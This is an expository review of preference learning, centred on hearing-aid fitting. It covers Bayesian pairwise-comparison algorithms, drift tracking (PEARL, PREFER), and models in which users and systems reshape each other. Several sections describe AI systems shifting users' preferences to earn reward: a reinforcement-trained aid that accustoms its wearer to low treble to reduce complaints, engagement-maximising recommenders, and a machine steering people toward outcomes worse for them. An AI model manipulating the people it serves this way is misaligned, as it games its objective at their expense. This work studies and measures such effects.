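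This account is one man's recollection, and stopping the whistling may have helped as much as softening the sound. Still, wearers complain to the company about a tinny aid within weeks, while someone who fails to hear a grandchild's soft voice a year later and blames the grandchild for mumbling may never complain.

Fitting below target is routine in at least one large market. *Characteristics of Older Adults Seeking Hearing Aids for the First Time* (2026) covers 82,834 people aged 55 and over in mainland China whose first fittings in 2023 used software from the manufacturer Oticon. The software offers three adaptation levels, and only the third applies the full target. Dispensers left 87.2% of ears at the first level and 7.1% at the second. Only 5.7% started at the full target.

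Wong and colleagues, two of whom list Oticon's parent company as their affiliation, suggest that dispensers have adapted to new wearers who find amplified sound startling. That is plausible, but the records contain only the settings, not the reasons for them. A dispenser may have lowered the gain because the customer winced, because earlier customers had winced, or because the software suggested it.

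The data suggest that individual preference had little to do with it. For 70% of people, the hearing thresholds entered for the left and right ears were identical, which is implausible for so many people. Wong and colleagues think that these were probably quick demonstrations, for which dispensers copied one ear's results to the other or typed in a typical audiogram. If the audiogram was wrong, the target was wrong too, so a setting "below target" may have given the person too little gain or about the right amount.

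The records also cover only the first session, so they can't show whether the gain later rose, whether people bought the aids, or whether low gain kept anyone from giving up. A high share of low settings is evidence of how dispensers fit the aids, but it is very weak evidence of what wearers want.

### The dispute over first reactions

Mueller thinks audiologists give in too soon. When a new wearer says everything seems loud, Mueller would answer that it should, because the person hasn't heard these sounds for years, and that a few days of use will help. He expects about 60% of people to want a gain within 3 dB of the NAL-NL2 target, and the rest to split evenly between wanting more and wanting less. On that estimate, an audiologist who lowers the gain for every new wearer makes a mistake with most of them.

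Mueller's "few days" is hard to reconcile with the two years that NAL's 11 wearers took, and there is little evidence that annoying sounds soon become less annoying. If an audiologist promises Ruth relief within days and it doesn't come, the audiologist may lose her trust. Mueller does accept that some people will refuse anything close to the target, and for them he would start with less gain and raise it at later visits or automatically.

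Researchers at WS Audiology, which owns Widex, take nearly the opposite view. They think a person's taste in sound is useful clinical information that audiologists should collect before the fitting. In *Sound Preference Predicts Real-Life Hearing Aid Preference*, Lelic, Marmel and Balling (2026) had people compare recordings of two hearing aid designs in five everyday scenes, such as a kitchen and a noisy restaurant. One design emphasised the target sound, and the other kept a more natural balance with the background. Seventeen people who preferred one design, 12 of them new to hearing aids, then took both kinds of aid home and alternated between them daily for two weeks. Fifteen chose the aid that matched their original preference.

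If first reactions usually faded within days, the match should have been weaker. But the clinicians told participants which aid suited them before the trial began, and Wu and colleagues' review gives good reason to think such a remark can affect later preferences. Lelic and colleagues acknowledge this, and that two weeks may be too short to show adaptation. They excluded people with no preference. There may be many such people, since only about 40% of patients in an earlier evaluation had a moderate or strong preference. The company sells hearing aids, its clinics collected the data, and the conference published the manuscript without review.

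Their evidence is also more about the character of the sound than its level. Ruth could have a lasting preference for a natural background but only a temporary dislike of treble. An audiologist could then follow her preference about the background when choosing her aid, but question her dislike of treble when setting its gain.

Munro and Lutman's study is better evidence for lasting preferences about gain, because six months with more treble did not make its participants like it. If their audiologist had kept the standard setting and waited for their preference to change, they would have spent half a year with a sound they liked less. But if an audiologist lowers the gain as a temporary concession, the risk is that nobody revisits it, because a wearer who seems content gives the audiologist no obvious reason to raise it.

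None of these studies randomly assigned new wearers to start at the full target or well below it and then counted how many still wore their aids a year later. Without that comparison, nobody knows how many people would be kept from giving up their aids by starting with less gain, or how many would be left permanently with too little.

In the meantime, Ruth's audiologist can follow her preference provisionally. He might turn the treble down by 4 dB, record the change as a concession, and book a visit in three months to compare both settings again and repeat the test with soft speech. He could also store the full target as a second program for her to try at home. But if she is free to choose, she will probably spend most of those months listening to the setting she already likes, and he will learn little about whether she could have got used to the other one.

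## Algorithms that learn preferences from comparisons and corrections

An app that asks Ruth to compare pairs of settings needs a rule for turning her unreliable choices into an estimate of what she wants. Most such software uses nearly the same rule.

### A statistical model of noisy choice

The rule goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who published it in 1927. Each setting x has a value f(x) to the listener, which is the reward function under another name. Ruth's impression of a setting is its value plus a random error, and she picks whichever setting makes the better impression at that moment. If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the chance that she picks a over b is

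P(a over b) = Φ( (f(a) − f(b)) / (√2 σ) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. It gives 50% when the two values are equal and approaches 100% as a's advantage grows. The √2 appears because both impressions contain an error.

Suppose Ruth's ideal treble gain is 4 dB below target, f falls by 0.25 for every decibel away from it, and σ is 1. The noise is then as large as the effect of a 4 dB change. If she compares her ideal with a setting 2 dB lower, the values differ by 0.5 and she picks her ideal 64% of the time. An app given the size of this difference but not its direction would start with a 50% probability that she prefers either setting, and after one answer it would calculate a 64% probability that she prefers the one she picked. Reaching 95% would require her to pick one setting six more times than the other, which would take about 20 comparisons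 on average.

If the other setting is 12 dB below her ideal, the values differ by 3 and she picks her ideal 98% of the time, so one answer is nearly enough to identify the better setting. An app can therefore rule out bad settings quickly, but it needs many answers to choose between good ones.

The same model can handle corrections. When Ruth turns the volume down by 3 dB, the app can record that she prefers the new setting to the old one. Her correction doesn't show that the new setting is her ideal, since wearers often stop adjusting as soon as the sound is acceptable.

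### Choosing the next pair

An app cannot try every pair of settings, so it should ask the questions that teach it most. Ignatenko, Kondrashov and colleagues (2021), in *On Preference Learning Based on Sequential Bayesian Optimization with Pairwise Comparison*, designed a procedure for this at the manufacturer GN. The software keeps a probability distribution over the listener's ideal setting and updates it by Bayes' rule after each answer, so that ideals which made the answer likely gain probability. For the next comparison, it keeps the last winner and draws several possible challengers from the current distribution. It then picks the challenger with the highest expected information:

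information = uncertainty about the answer − uncertainty that would remain if the ideal were known

The second term removes the uncertainty that is only noise. If the app is certain that two settings are equally good, Ruth's answer is unpredictable, but the app learns nothing from it. A good question is one whose predicted answer depends on which of the possible ideals is Ruth's.

This version has been tested only on simulated listeners. Ignatenko and colleagues ran it ten times, each time with two made-up parameters, a random ideal setting and 30 comparisons. The estimate was good after fewer than 20 comparisons. However, the simulated answers came from the same formula that the software used to interpret them, so the test could not show whether real listeners fit the model.

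### Learning five frequency bands at once

A real aid has more parameters. Five frequency bands with eight possible gains each give 8⁵, or 32,768, combinations. *Efficient Personalization of Amplification in Hearing Aids via Multiband Bayesian Machine Learning* (Ni, Lobarinas and Kehtarnavaz, 2024) treats the bands as independent, so the software has to rank only eight gains per band, which form 28 pairs. It learns about all five bands from each comparison. It also assumes that the user values neighbouring gains similarly, so an answer about one gain informs its estimate of the next.

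Eight adults with mild to moderate hearing loss completed the 28 comparisons in under ten minutes, listening to short sentences in background babble. An earlier method from the same laboratory had needed about 200 comparisons and an hour. In a later session, all eight preferred their personalised gain to a standard prescription, choosing it about six times as often on average. They scored no worse with it on a short word test.

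The assumption that bands are independent has weaker support. Ni and colleagues tested it only in a simulation, where the simulated listener preferred whichever set of gains was more similar to a fixed ideal. A real listener may find a sound tinny because it has too much treble or too little bass. And since each answer counts for every band, someone who picks a setting for its treble is also recorded as preferring its bass. One participant ended up with 12 dB more than prescribed between 500 and 1,000 hertz and 9 dB less in the next band up. This could be an unusual taste, but 28 noisy answers could easily produce it too. The personalised settings also gave nearly 3 dB more gain per band on average, so participants may have preferred them partly because they were louder.

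### Reducing 24 dimensions to 15 presets

Vyas, Brummet and colleagues (2022), in *Personalizing over-the-counter hearing aids using pairwise comparisons*, reduced the number of settings before asking listeners to compare any. They described each setting with 24 numbers, the sound levels it produces at the eardrum at eight frequencies for soft, medium and loud sounds. They then computed NAL-NL2 targets for 934 audiograms from an American health survey and grouped similar targets. Fifteen presets were enough to bring 95% of people with mild to moderate losses within 5 dB of their target at medium level. Because every preset is an average of NAL-NL2 targets, a listener who wants a sound unlike anything the formula prescribes will not find it among them.

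Choosing among the presets is a bandit problem, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). A gambler with several machines has to divide their money between trying unfamiliar ones and playing the one that has paid best so far. In the "duelling" version, the learner finds out only which of two options did better.

Vyas and colleagues had 35 adults with hearing loss compare every pair of presets four times. Each participant made 420 comparisons, which took most of them a three-hour session. The median participant picked the same preset all four times for 41% of pairs and picked each preset twice for 19%. Random answers would give 12.5% and 37.5%, so the participants' answers contained real preferences and a lot of noise.

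The standard model implies that one preset should beat each of the others more than half the time, unless two are tied for best. Only eight of the 35 participants had such a preset. The model could still be right, because four noisy answers can easily produce a tie or the wrong winner, but software cannot count on finding a clear winner. The researchers therefore scored each preset by its chance of beating another picked at random. Most participants had one high-scoring preset or a small group of them, usually with similar sound.

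Their algorithm uses this similarity by first comparing a few widely different presets to estimate roughly where the listener's ideal lies, then comparing the presets near that point. It needed a median of 25 comparisons to find a preset whose score was within 0.05 of the best, half as many as the best existing method needed.

The 420 comparisons per person came from real listeners, but the figure of 25 came from simulated ones. Each simulated listener chose between presets at random, with probabilities set by a real participant's choices. If the participant had chosen preset A over B in three of four trials, the simulated listener chose A 75% of the time. This probably makes the simulated listeners too consistent. A person who chooses a preset 80% of the time has a 41% chance of choosing it in all four trials, and the simulated listener would then choose it every time.

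### Learning during everyday use

Some of the apparent inconsistency in wearers' answers may come from the listening situation. In *Measuring and modeling context-dependent preferences for hearing aid settings*, Pasta, Petersen and colleagues (2022) gave experienced wearers an app that offered four levels of one feature each week, either noise reduction, brightness or gain for soft sounds. In data from six people, information about the listening situation improved predictions of which level they preferred. Pasta and colleagues point out that training an aid assumes one preference per context, and that inconsistent answers may mean the aid classifies contexts too coarsely. Ruth might want more treble in a café when talking to a friend than when reading alone.

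Software can allow for this by learning f(x, c), where c is the context. But it then has fewer answers for each context, and f still does not change over time.

Comparing pairs is also a nuisance in daily life. In *A Probabilistic Modeling Approach to Hearing Loss Compensation*, van de Laar and de Vries (2016) proposed that the wearer instead signal only approval or dissatisfaction. After approval, the system stores a few seconds of sound as an example of good processing. After a complaint, it draws a new setting at random from its current distribution over preferred settings, a method called Thompson sampling. They simulated the signal processing but did not run a clinical trial.

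In *A Probabilistic Generative Model for Spectral Speech Enhancement* (March 2026), Hidalgo-Araya, Trésor and colleagues describe a more ambitious design, a hearing aid in which one statistical model would cover the sound processing, the surroundings and the wearer's "like" or "dislike" responses. They consider simple paired comparisons unsuitable for everyday use because the wearer has to remember one sound while judging another, and each answer gives little information.

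Ten years after the first proposal, Hidalgo-Araya and colleagues have built and tested only the sound processing. On 824 recordings of noisy speech, it raised a standard quality score from 1.95 to 2.17, using about 85 parameters. A neural network with nearly a million parameters scored 3.62. They held constant the setting that a wearer's responses would control, and they leave the part that learns from those responses to a later paper.

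A system that looks for a new setting only after a complaint will also keep the first one Ruth does not mind, so the setting it ends on will depend on the starting gain.

### What happens when the preference moves

None of these hearing aid methods accounts for changes in f over time. They apply Bayes' rule in a way that ignores the order of the answers, so an answer from Ruth's first week counts as much as one from this morning. Ignatenko and colleagues suggest that their step-by-step updating could track a changing preference, but they did not test this, and their update has no term for such a change.

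Suppose an app estimates Ruth's ideal by averaging the gains she chooses, and that her choices scatter around it with a standard deviation of 5 dB, roughly as repeated self-adjustments do in the laboratory. She makes 30 choices while her ideal is 6 dB below target. Her ideal then moves to 2 dB below, and she makes ten more. The app's estimate is now 5 dB below target, 3 dB lower than her new ideal. Its standard error has fallen from 0.9 to 0.8 dB, so the estimate appears slightly more precise even though it is now wrong. She would have to make 90 choices after the change to bring the estimate within 1 dB of her new ideal.

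The app may never collect those choices. If it offers her only settings that are likely to be her ideal according to its current estimate, it will almost never offer 2 dB below target, which is nearly four standard errors from that estimate. It will keep offering her choices between settings near her old ideal.

*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) describes a simulation in which a system was trained on ten simulated users with ten options to choose from, and then every user's preferences were reversed. A version that always picked the option with the highest predicted rating scored 0.711 on a scale from 0 to 1, while random choice scored 0.776. The system kept offering the options that users had liked before the reversal. It received poor ratings for them, but those ratings gave it no information about the options it had stopped trying.

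### Giving recent answers more weight

The simplest way for software to handle shifting preferences is to keep only the user's latest answers, which is called a sliding window, or to reduce the weight of every old answer a little each time a new one arrives.

It is difficult to decide how quickly an algorithm should discount old choices. If Ruth's app averages only her last ten choices, it will catch up with a sudden change after ten more, but its estimate will have a standard error of 1.6 dB. Averaging the last 100 reduces the error to 0.5 dB, but the app then takes ten times as long to catch up. Since the average new wearer's preferred gain probably rises by no more than 2 dB in a year, the ten-choice average would swing randomly by almost as much as the drift it was meant to follow. To have an 80% chance of telling a 2 dB change from noise, the app would need about 100 choices from before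 the change and 100 from after it. An app used every day could gather that many in a year, but a clinic could not.

Forgetting everything at the same rate is also wasteful. If Ruth has come to like more treble but feels the same about bass, the app will throw away good evidence about bass and have to ask her about it again.

### Detecting errors and exploring again

PEARL tries to forget only where its predictions have failed. It chooses among several chatbot replies to a user's message, with a small neural network that predicts how the user would rate each one. The user sees and rates only the chosen reply. PEARL picks the reply with the highest score:

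score = predicted rating + γ × ε × σ

In this formula, σ is the system's uncertainty about replies of that kind, rather than the noise in a choice, and it is high when there is little evidence about them. ε is the running average of the system's recent prediction errors for this user, and γ is a constant. When predictions are accurate, ε is small and the system shows the reply it predicts the user will like best, but as errors grow, ε rises and the system tries replies for which its predictions are less certain.

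After each rating, the new ε is 0.3 times the old one plus 0.7 times the latest error. Suppose ε is 0.10 and a user gives 0.3 to a reply with a predicted score of 0.8. The error is 0.5, so this one rating raises ε to 0.38 and nearly quadruples the bonus for exploring.

PEARL forgets selectively by raising σ, its uncertainty about a reply. In standard methods, each rating lowers the uncertainty about similar replies, and nothing raises it again. PEARL raises it when an error is larger than the user's running average, but only for replies similar to the misjudged one. If a user tires of long answers but still wants formal ones, the system should become uncertain about length and stay confident about formality.

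Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested this on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated replies from 21 language models. They simulated drift by inverting some users' ratings after the initial training, so that their best replies became their worst. The table gives the average rating of the chosen replies, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Users with inverted ratings | PEARL | Highest predicted rating, with updating | No updating | Random choice |
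|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.681 | 0.684 | 0.664 | 0.554 |
| 25% | 0.651 | 0.631 | 0.604 | 0.548 |
| 50% | 0.641 | 0.601 | 0.541 | 0.542 |
| 75% | 0.667 | 0.621 | 0.480 | 0.537 |

Whether the system kept learning made the largest difference. A system that stopped learning did no better than chance when half the users' preferences were inverted, and worse than chance when three quarters were. PEARL gave a modest further improvement, with almost no loss in performance when preferences were stable. With half the users' preferences inverted, the best sliding window scored only 0.560, well below a system that never discounted old evidence. Turning off only PEARL's selective forgetting lowered its score from 0.641 to 0.616.

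These scores were measured after ten passes through the same conversations. After one pass, PEARL's lead was too small to distinguish from chance with half the users inverted, and it was behind with a quarter inverted. Real users do not repeat their conversations ten times, so the one-pass results may be closer to what they would experience.

An upside-down rating is also an unusual kind of drift because it reverses all of a person's tastes, while the argument for selective forgetting is that people usually change in only some respects. PEARL kept a lead of 3.6 points when the change was spread over three passes, but this is still much faster than gain adaptation. A shift of 2 dB over a year would rarely cause an error that stood out from Ruth's ordinary inconsistency. A few careless answers on a bad day, however, could look like a change of taste and set off unwanted experiments with her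 hearing aid.

### Following gradual drift in product summaries

*PREFER* (Roy, Capponi and Goyal, 2026) allows for gradual change from the start. Its system summarises product reviews according to what a shopper cares about, such as durability, price or ease of use. It represents these interests as weights that add up to one and may shift at every interaction. The shopper scores each summary, and the system raises the weights of the aspects the summary emphasised if the score is higher than that person's usual scores, or lowers them if it is lower. No weight can fall to zero, so an interest that has faded can return.

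PREFER adds randomness when it chooses which review sentences to include, so that it doesn't settle too early. The randomness decreases with the number of interactions until it reaches a minimum. This suits a shopper whose tastes are unknown at first and stable afterwards. But if the shopper's interests change after a year, the system will be exploring at its lowest rate when it needs to learn the new ones. PEARL's exploration depends on recent errors instead, so it can increase at any time.

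In tests with simulated feedback on Amazon reviews, PREFER got better at choosing sentences that matched the user's interests. When Roy and colleagues asked people to compare summaries tailored to a given scenario with generic ones, people preferred the tailored summary 69.9% of the time. This is evidence that people value summaries suited to their needs, but the comparison did not test whether PREFER could follow a real person's changing interests.

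### Drift that the system may have caused

Both methods treat drift as something the system does not cause. In the PEARL experiments, the researchers inverted the ratings at a fixed moment, regardless of which replies the system had shown. PREFER's model lets a shopper's interests change over time, but not in response to the summaries. A tracker of this kind responds the same way whether Ruth wants less treble because she has taken a job in a noisy kitchen or because her hearing aid has accustomed her to less.

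Prediction errors are a particularly poor way to detect a change that the system has caused, because such a change can make its predictions more accurate. If Ruth gradually gets used to the gain her aid has learned, her choices will move toward the aid's predictions. The errors will shrink, and an aid that tries other settings only when its predictions are wrong will stop offering her alternatives.

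## Models in which the user and the system change each other

If Ruth gets used to whatever gain her hearing aid provides while the aid learns from her adjustments, the gain she prefers and the gain it provides move towards each other. A short calculation shows where they meet.

### A model with two speeds

Let p be Ruth's preferred gain and g the aid's current gain, both in decibels relative to the prescribed target. Each week, her preference moves a fraction a of the way towards the aid's gain, and the gain moves a fraction b of the way towards her preference:

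new p = p + a(g − p)

new g = g + b(p − g)

So a is the speed at which Ruth adapts and b the speed at which the aid learns. Every week the gap between them shrinks to 1 − a − b times its previous size, and as long as a and b add up to less than 1 it closes smoothly. To find the meeting point, multiply the first equation by b and the second by a, then add them. The two changes, ab(g − p) and ab(p − g), cancel out, so bp + ag never changes. When p and g have both reached the same value x, this quantity equals (a + b)x, which gives

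x = (b p₀ + a g₀) / (a + b)

where p₀ and g₀ are the starting values. The result is a weighted average of what Ruth first wanted and what the aid first provided.

Suppose she starts out wanting 10 dB less than the target, the aid starts at the target, and a = 0.1. The table shows how her preference and the aid's setting change for a fast-learning aid (b = 0.3) and a slow one (b = 0.05).

| Week | Fast aid: Ruth wants | Fast aid: gain | Slow aid: Ruth wants | Slow aid: gain |
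|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.0 dB | 0.0 dB | −10.0 dB | 0.0 dB |
| 1 | −9.0 dB | −3.0 dB | −9.0 dB | −0.5 dB |
| 5 | −7.7 dB | −6.9 dB | −6.3 dB | −1.9 dB |
| 20 | −7.5 dB | −7.5 dB | −3.6 dB | −3.2 dB |
| Eventually | −7.5 dB | −7.5 dB | −3.3 dB | −3.3 dB |

An engineer might choose b for an unrelated reason, such as smoothing out careless adjustments, but the choice changes what Ruth ends up wanting by more than 4 dB. She appears perfectly satisfied at the end either way. The fast aid ends up 2.5 dB away from what she wanted at first and the slow one 6.7 dB away, although the slow one may let her hear more soft speech.

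Delaying the learning also changes the result. If the fast aid stays on target for the first four weeks, as one group's aids did in Palmer's timing trial, Ruth's preference rises to −6.6 dB before learning begins, and her preference and the aid's setting meet at −4.9 dB.

The model can reproduce the crossover trial by Mueller, Hornsby and Weber, in which starting gains 12 dB apart led to trained gains 9 dB apart, but only if wearers' preferences moved three times as fast as the aids learned. The second period would then undo most of the first period's effect, so the order of the periods would shift the results by only about 1 dB, which would be easy to miss in a comparison of 12 people. But preferences that move so far in two weeks are hard to reconcile with Munro and Lutman's finding that participants had not come to prefer the extra treble after six months.

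### Noise, limits and a fixed part of preference

The model leaves out at least three things, and each of them changes its predictions.

Ruth's adjustments are noisy. Suppose each week's adjustment misses her true preference by a random error with a standard deviation of 5 dB. The aid follows the error part of the way, Ruth gets used to the result, and neither has any tendency to return to where it was. Each error therefore moves the meeting point permanently, by ab/(a + b) times the error's size. With the fast aid, a typical error moves it by about 0.4 dB, and 100 weeks of errors would typically move it by nearly 4 dB. With the slow aid, the 100-week figure is 1.7 dB. Noise in Ruth's adjustments thus makes her preference drift, and the drift is largest with the fast aid, even though that aid otherwise best preserves her original preference.

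People may also adapt only up to a limit. If Ruth's preference can move by only 2 dB, about the most that new wearers seem to adapt on average in a year, she ends up preferring −8 dB with either aid, however fast it learns.

Finally, part of a preference may be fixed. If a weak pull moves Ruth's preference 1% of the way back towards −10 dB each week, her preference and the aid's setting can both settle only at −10 dB, whatever the two speeds. With the slow aid, though, her preference would take about four years to move halfway back from −3.3 dB to −10 dB, so in a six-month trial she would seem to have a stable new preference.

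### Familiarity, surprise and fading pleasure

Most research on such models concerns recommender systems, which choose the videos, products or posts each user sees. In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) criticized researchers for often inventing the rule for how users' preferences change, and derived three rules from psychology instead.

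Their rule for mere exposure, the tendency to like things more as they become familiar, is the first equation of the two-speed model, except that it uses a list of numbers to describe the user's tastes and a similar list to describe each item. They cite an experiment in which people repeatedly saw pictures of made-up products with different proportions. Each extra showing raised the rated attractiveness of those proportions by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but by only 0.03 points when the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was.

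Hedonic adaptation is the return of enjoyment to a baseline, and the model represents this as a pull towards a fixed preference. The evidence fits the model only loosely. In one study, people's enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute in. This change is in the opposite direction to mere exposure, but it shows pleasure fading, not quite a taste returning to its baseline. For repeated noise, the case closest to Ruth's refrigerator, Curmei and colleagues describe the evidence on adaptation as inconclusive.

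The third rule comes from operant conditioning, in which rewards and punishments shape behaviour. Under this rule, a user's taste moves towards an item that turns out better than recent ones and away from one that turns out worse. Curmei and colleagues simulated this with a recommender that always showed the item with the highest predicted rating. The simulated user liked the item more and more until expectations caught up. Then one slightly disappointing experience led to a decline into complete boredom, from which the user eventually recovered by taking up something else. The researchers know of no psychological experiment that found such cycles, so either the simulation predicts something new or the equation is wrong. Their proposed method includes testing the rules against data from a real recommender, but they did not do this.

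In one of their simulations, a recommender showed only items in the direction the user's tastes had just been moving. When tastes were fixed, it did worse than a standard recommender. When tastes shifted through mere exposure, it beat the standard one on both engagement and the diversity of what people consumed, because it kept pushing them toward new tastes. A company that compared the two recommenders on those measures would release the one that interfered more with its users.

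### Whether the speed of learning always matters

In the two-speed model, Ruth and her aid can settle at any point where p equals g, so the speeds determine where they settle. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) analyses a system in which the speeds matter less. The recommender chooses among a fixed set of items and shows those with higher predicted ratings more often. It estimates the user's tastes from past ratings and assumes that those tastes never change, but each item it shows shifts them slightly toward that item.

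This system can settle only where the user's tastes match the average of the items that the recommender would show to someone with those tastes. Changing how fast the user's tastes move relative to the algorithm alters the path but not the set of possible resting points. Two simulations ended at the same point, although the user's tastes changed at a hundredth of the algorithm's speed in one and at ten times its speed in the other. Ruth's aid can provide exactly the gain she wants and then stop pulling on her preferences, whereas a recommender with a limited catalogue keeps pulling on the user's tastes because it keeps showing a mixture of items.

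How much the recommender explores matters more. If it explores a lot, there is only one resting point, and all users end up with the same tastes. If it mostly shows what it predicts the user will like, there are several resting points, and early tastes influence which one the user reaches. The switch can be abrupt. In an example with three items, three users with different initial tastes converged when the parameter that favours high predicted ratings was 7, but diverged when it was 8. When there are several resting points, the speeds might still help determine which one a user reaches, but Lankireddy and colleagues left that question for later work. They also assumed that both the user and the algorithm change more and more slowly, so their result does not cover an aid that keeps learning at a constant speed.

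In the one-user model, the algorithm always estimates the user's tastes accurately in the end, even though it wrongly assumes they are fixed. With several users, a recommender that pools their data can also pass tastes from one user to another. In one simulation, a person who made 2% of the visits ended up with the same tastes as a similar user who made 49%. When the two visited equally often, the algorithm could distinguish them, and their tastes diverged.

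### Side effects and rewards

Of the systems described so far, only the recommender that followed the direction of change benefits from moving the user's preference. Ruth's aid follows her adjustments, and her adaptation is a side effect. Suppose instead that a developer scores the aid by how few complaints it receives in a year and trains it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system's behaviour by trial and error to raise its total score. High treble gain can make an aid whistle. If the aid keeps the treble low for the first month and Ruth gets used to that, it will whistle less and draw fewer complaints for the remaining eleven months. Training would reinforce this strategy even if nobody had thought of it.

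A myopic system is scored only on the user's immediate response, so it gets no credit for changing the user now to get better responses later. It can still change the user a great deal as a side effect, and that change may be as large as a deliberate one.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared the two kinds of system in a simulation. They scored the items users chose against the users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations. They also trained versions whose reward included the second and third scores, to penalise shifts away from those preferences.

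| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender without the penalty produced the most engagement, but its choices had no value when judged by users' initial preferences. The myopic recommender shifted preferences in the same direction, but less. Adding the penalty largely solved the problem for the long-term recommender but reduced its engagement by 30%. The penalised versions predictably did better on the second and third scores, because the researchers trained them on those scores. The loss of engagement is the more informative result, because a company would have to be willing to accept it.

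Carroll and colleagues want developers to estimate such shifts before releasing a recommender. They train a neural network on records of what users saw and chose, so that it infers their current preferences and predicts their next choice. They then feed it recommendations from the proposed system, use it to simulate the user's choice, add that choice to the record and repeat. In their test, the network correctly ranked the penalised long-term system above the unpenalised one. However, it understated the harm from the unpenalised system, estimating its score by users' initial preferences at 1.28 when the true score was −0.08.

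Both standards of comparison are also debatable. If initial preferences are the standard, every new interest counts as damage, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge. They call the preferences that develop under random recommendations "natural", but in Lankireddy's model purely random recommendations draw everyone towards the average item in the catalogue, so random exposure also shapes preferences. A later framework, the dynamic reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), addresses the choice of standard.

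### What a simulation can establish

*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) notes that experiments on real users are realistic but short, and that platforms restrict them, while simulations can run for any length of time but depend on their assumptions. Simulations also let researchers run the same user through two different histories, which nobody can do with Ruth. A simulation can show that a mechanism is possible, since certain assumptions are enough to produce it, but not that real people behave as assumed. Carroll and colleagues deliberately made their simulated users more predictable when they had certain tastes, so that a recommender would benefit from shifting them toward those tastes. Their results show how long-term rewards can affect such users, but not how common such users are in reality.

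Replacing the equations with a language model does not remove the difficulty. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 simulated users, each played by a language model, browsed a film site that recommended only action and horror. After more than 20 pages, they tended to rate those genres higher and very different genres lower. This resembles the mere-exposure effect, but a language model may reproduce it because its training text includes plenty of human writing about fans and their habits. The researchers call for further validation.

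### Tests on real people

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden tested whether the speed at which a machine learns changes the behavior that it and a person settle into. In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (2023), 20 people each used a mouse or touchscreen to keep a bar as short as possible. The bar's height depended on both the person's input and a hidden number, which the machine kept adjusting to lower a score of its own. When the machine adjusted slowly, the two settled near the Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own action. When it adjusted quickly, they settled near a point that was better for the person, a Stackelberg equilibrium in which the person in effect led and the machine followed. *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (2024) reports the same shift among people recruited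 online.

According to theory, this would not have happened if the people had also adjusted in small steps, always in the direction that shortened the bar. So whether the machine's speed matters depends on how people adapt, and modelers have to make an assumption about that.

In another experiment with 20 people, Chasnov and colleagues rewarded the machine for influencing the person. It tried two slightly different rules for responding to the person, measured which one lowered its own cost, and moved towards that rule. After repeated rounds, it had steered the outcome to one that was best for itself and worse for the person, although people were still responding sensibly to the bar they saw. The machine never estimated what they wanted. Because people's goal was fixed throughout, the experiment shows that a simple learner can steer their actions, but not whether it can change their preferences.

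Field experiments come closer to preferences, but it is hard to tell from them whether a system has created a taste or discovered one. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a 2022 campaign on a Chinese short-video platform. For one week, between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted videos of celebrities telling people to go to bed. It did this for a randomly chosen tenth of users, and stopped for each user once one of these videos had appeared. In a sample of 200,000 users, the campaign raised late-night use by 14.75%. Eight weeks later, late-night use was still 3.6% higher than in the control group.

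Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some users less celebrity content than they would have liked, and that these users' response to the reminders corrected this. In the two-speed model, this would mean that p was high all along and g rose to match it. As evidence, Luo and colleagues point out that the recommender then showed more videos from categories that celebrity fans already watched, while use of live streams, which a different part of the platform handles, did not change.

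Alternatively, the reminders may have changed the users. In almost every category, people became more likely to watch what the platform recommended. This could mean that the recommender was choosing better videos within each category, or that people had become more willing to watch anything. Luo and colleagues consider the second explanation less likely but cannot fully exclude it. Their own account also does not easily explain why, over the following eight weeks, the share of celebrity videos in users' recommendations rose by only 0.6%, compared with 3.9% for games.

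Surveys can help because they measure the person separately from the feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid American users of X to spend about seven weeks in 2023 on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, which was randomly assigned. The final sample had 4,965 people. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm made views on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations, a small effect. It did not change which party people identified with or how they felt about the other side. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were already using it, even though that group was three times as large.

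This looks like path dependence, since turning off the algorithm did not undo its effect. Part of the explanation is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the switch, so the "chronological" feed still contained some of the algorithm's choices. An audiologist who turned off the learning in Ruth's aid but kept the trained gain would create the same situation.

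The two groups also differed from the start. The algorithmic feed was the default, and the 24% of participants who used the chronological one may have been easier to influence for reasons unrelated to their history. To rule this out, researchers would have to assign new users to a feed at random and switch some of them later.

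## Which of a person's changing preferences an AI system should serve

Suppose a trial revealed exactly how each setting of a hearing aid would change what Ruth wants over the coming year. Her audiologist still wouldn't know which setting to choose, because he would have to decide whether to satisfy the preferences she has now or the ones she would develop. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) expressed this problem mathematically, compared eight ways of resolving it and found faults in all of them.

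### A decision process with changeable preferences

AI researchers usually describe a system's task as a Markov decision process, which consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the system can take, the probability of each next state after each action, and a single reward function that scores what happens. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total score.

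A dynamic reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) has a whole family of reward functions, one for each condition the person's mind could be in. Carroll and colleagues label this condition θ, and it includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences. The transition rule becomes

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

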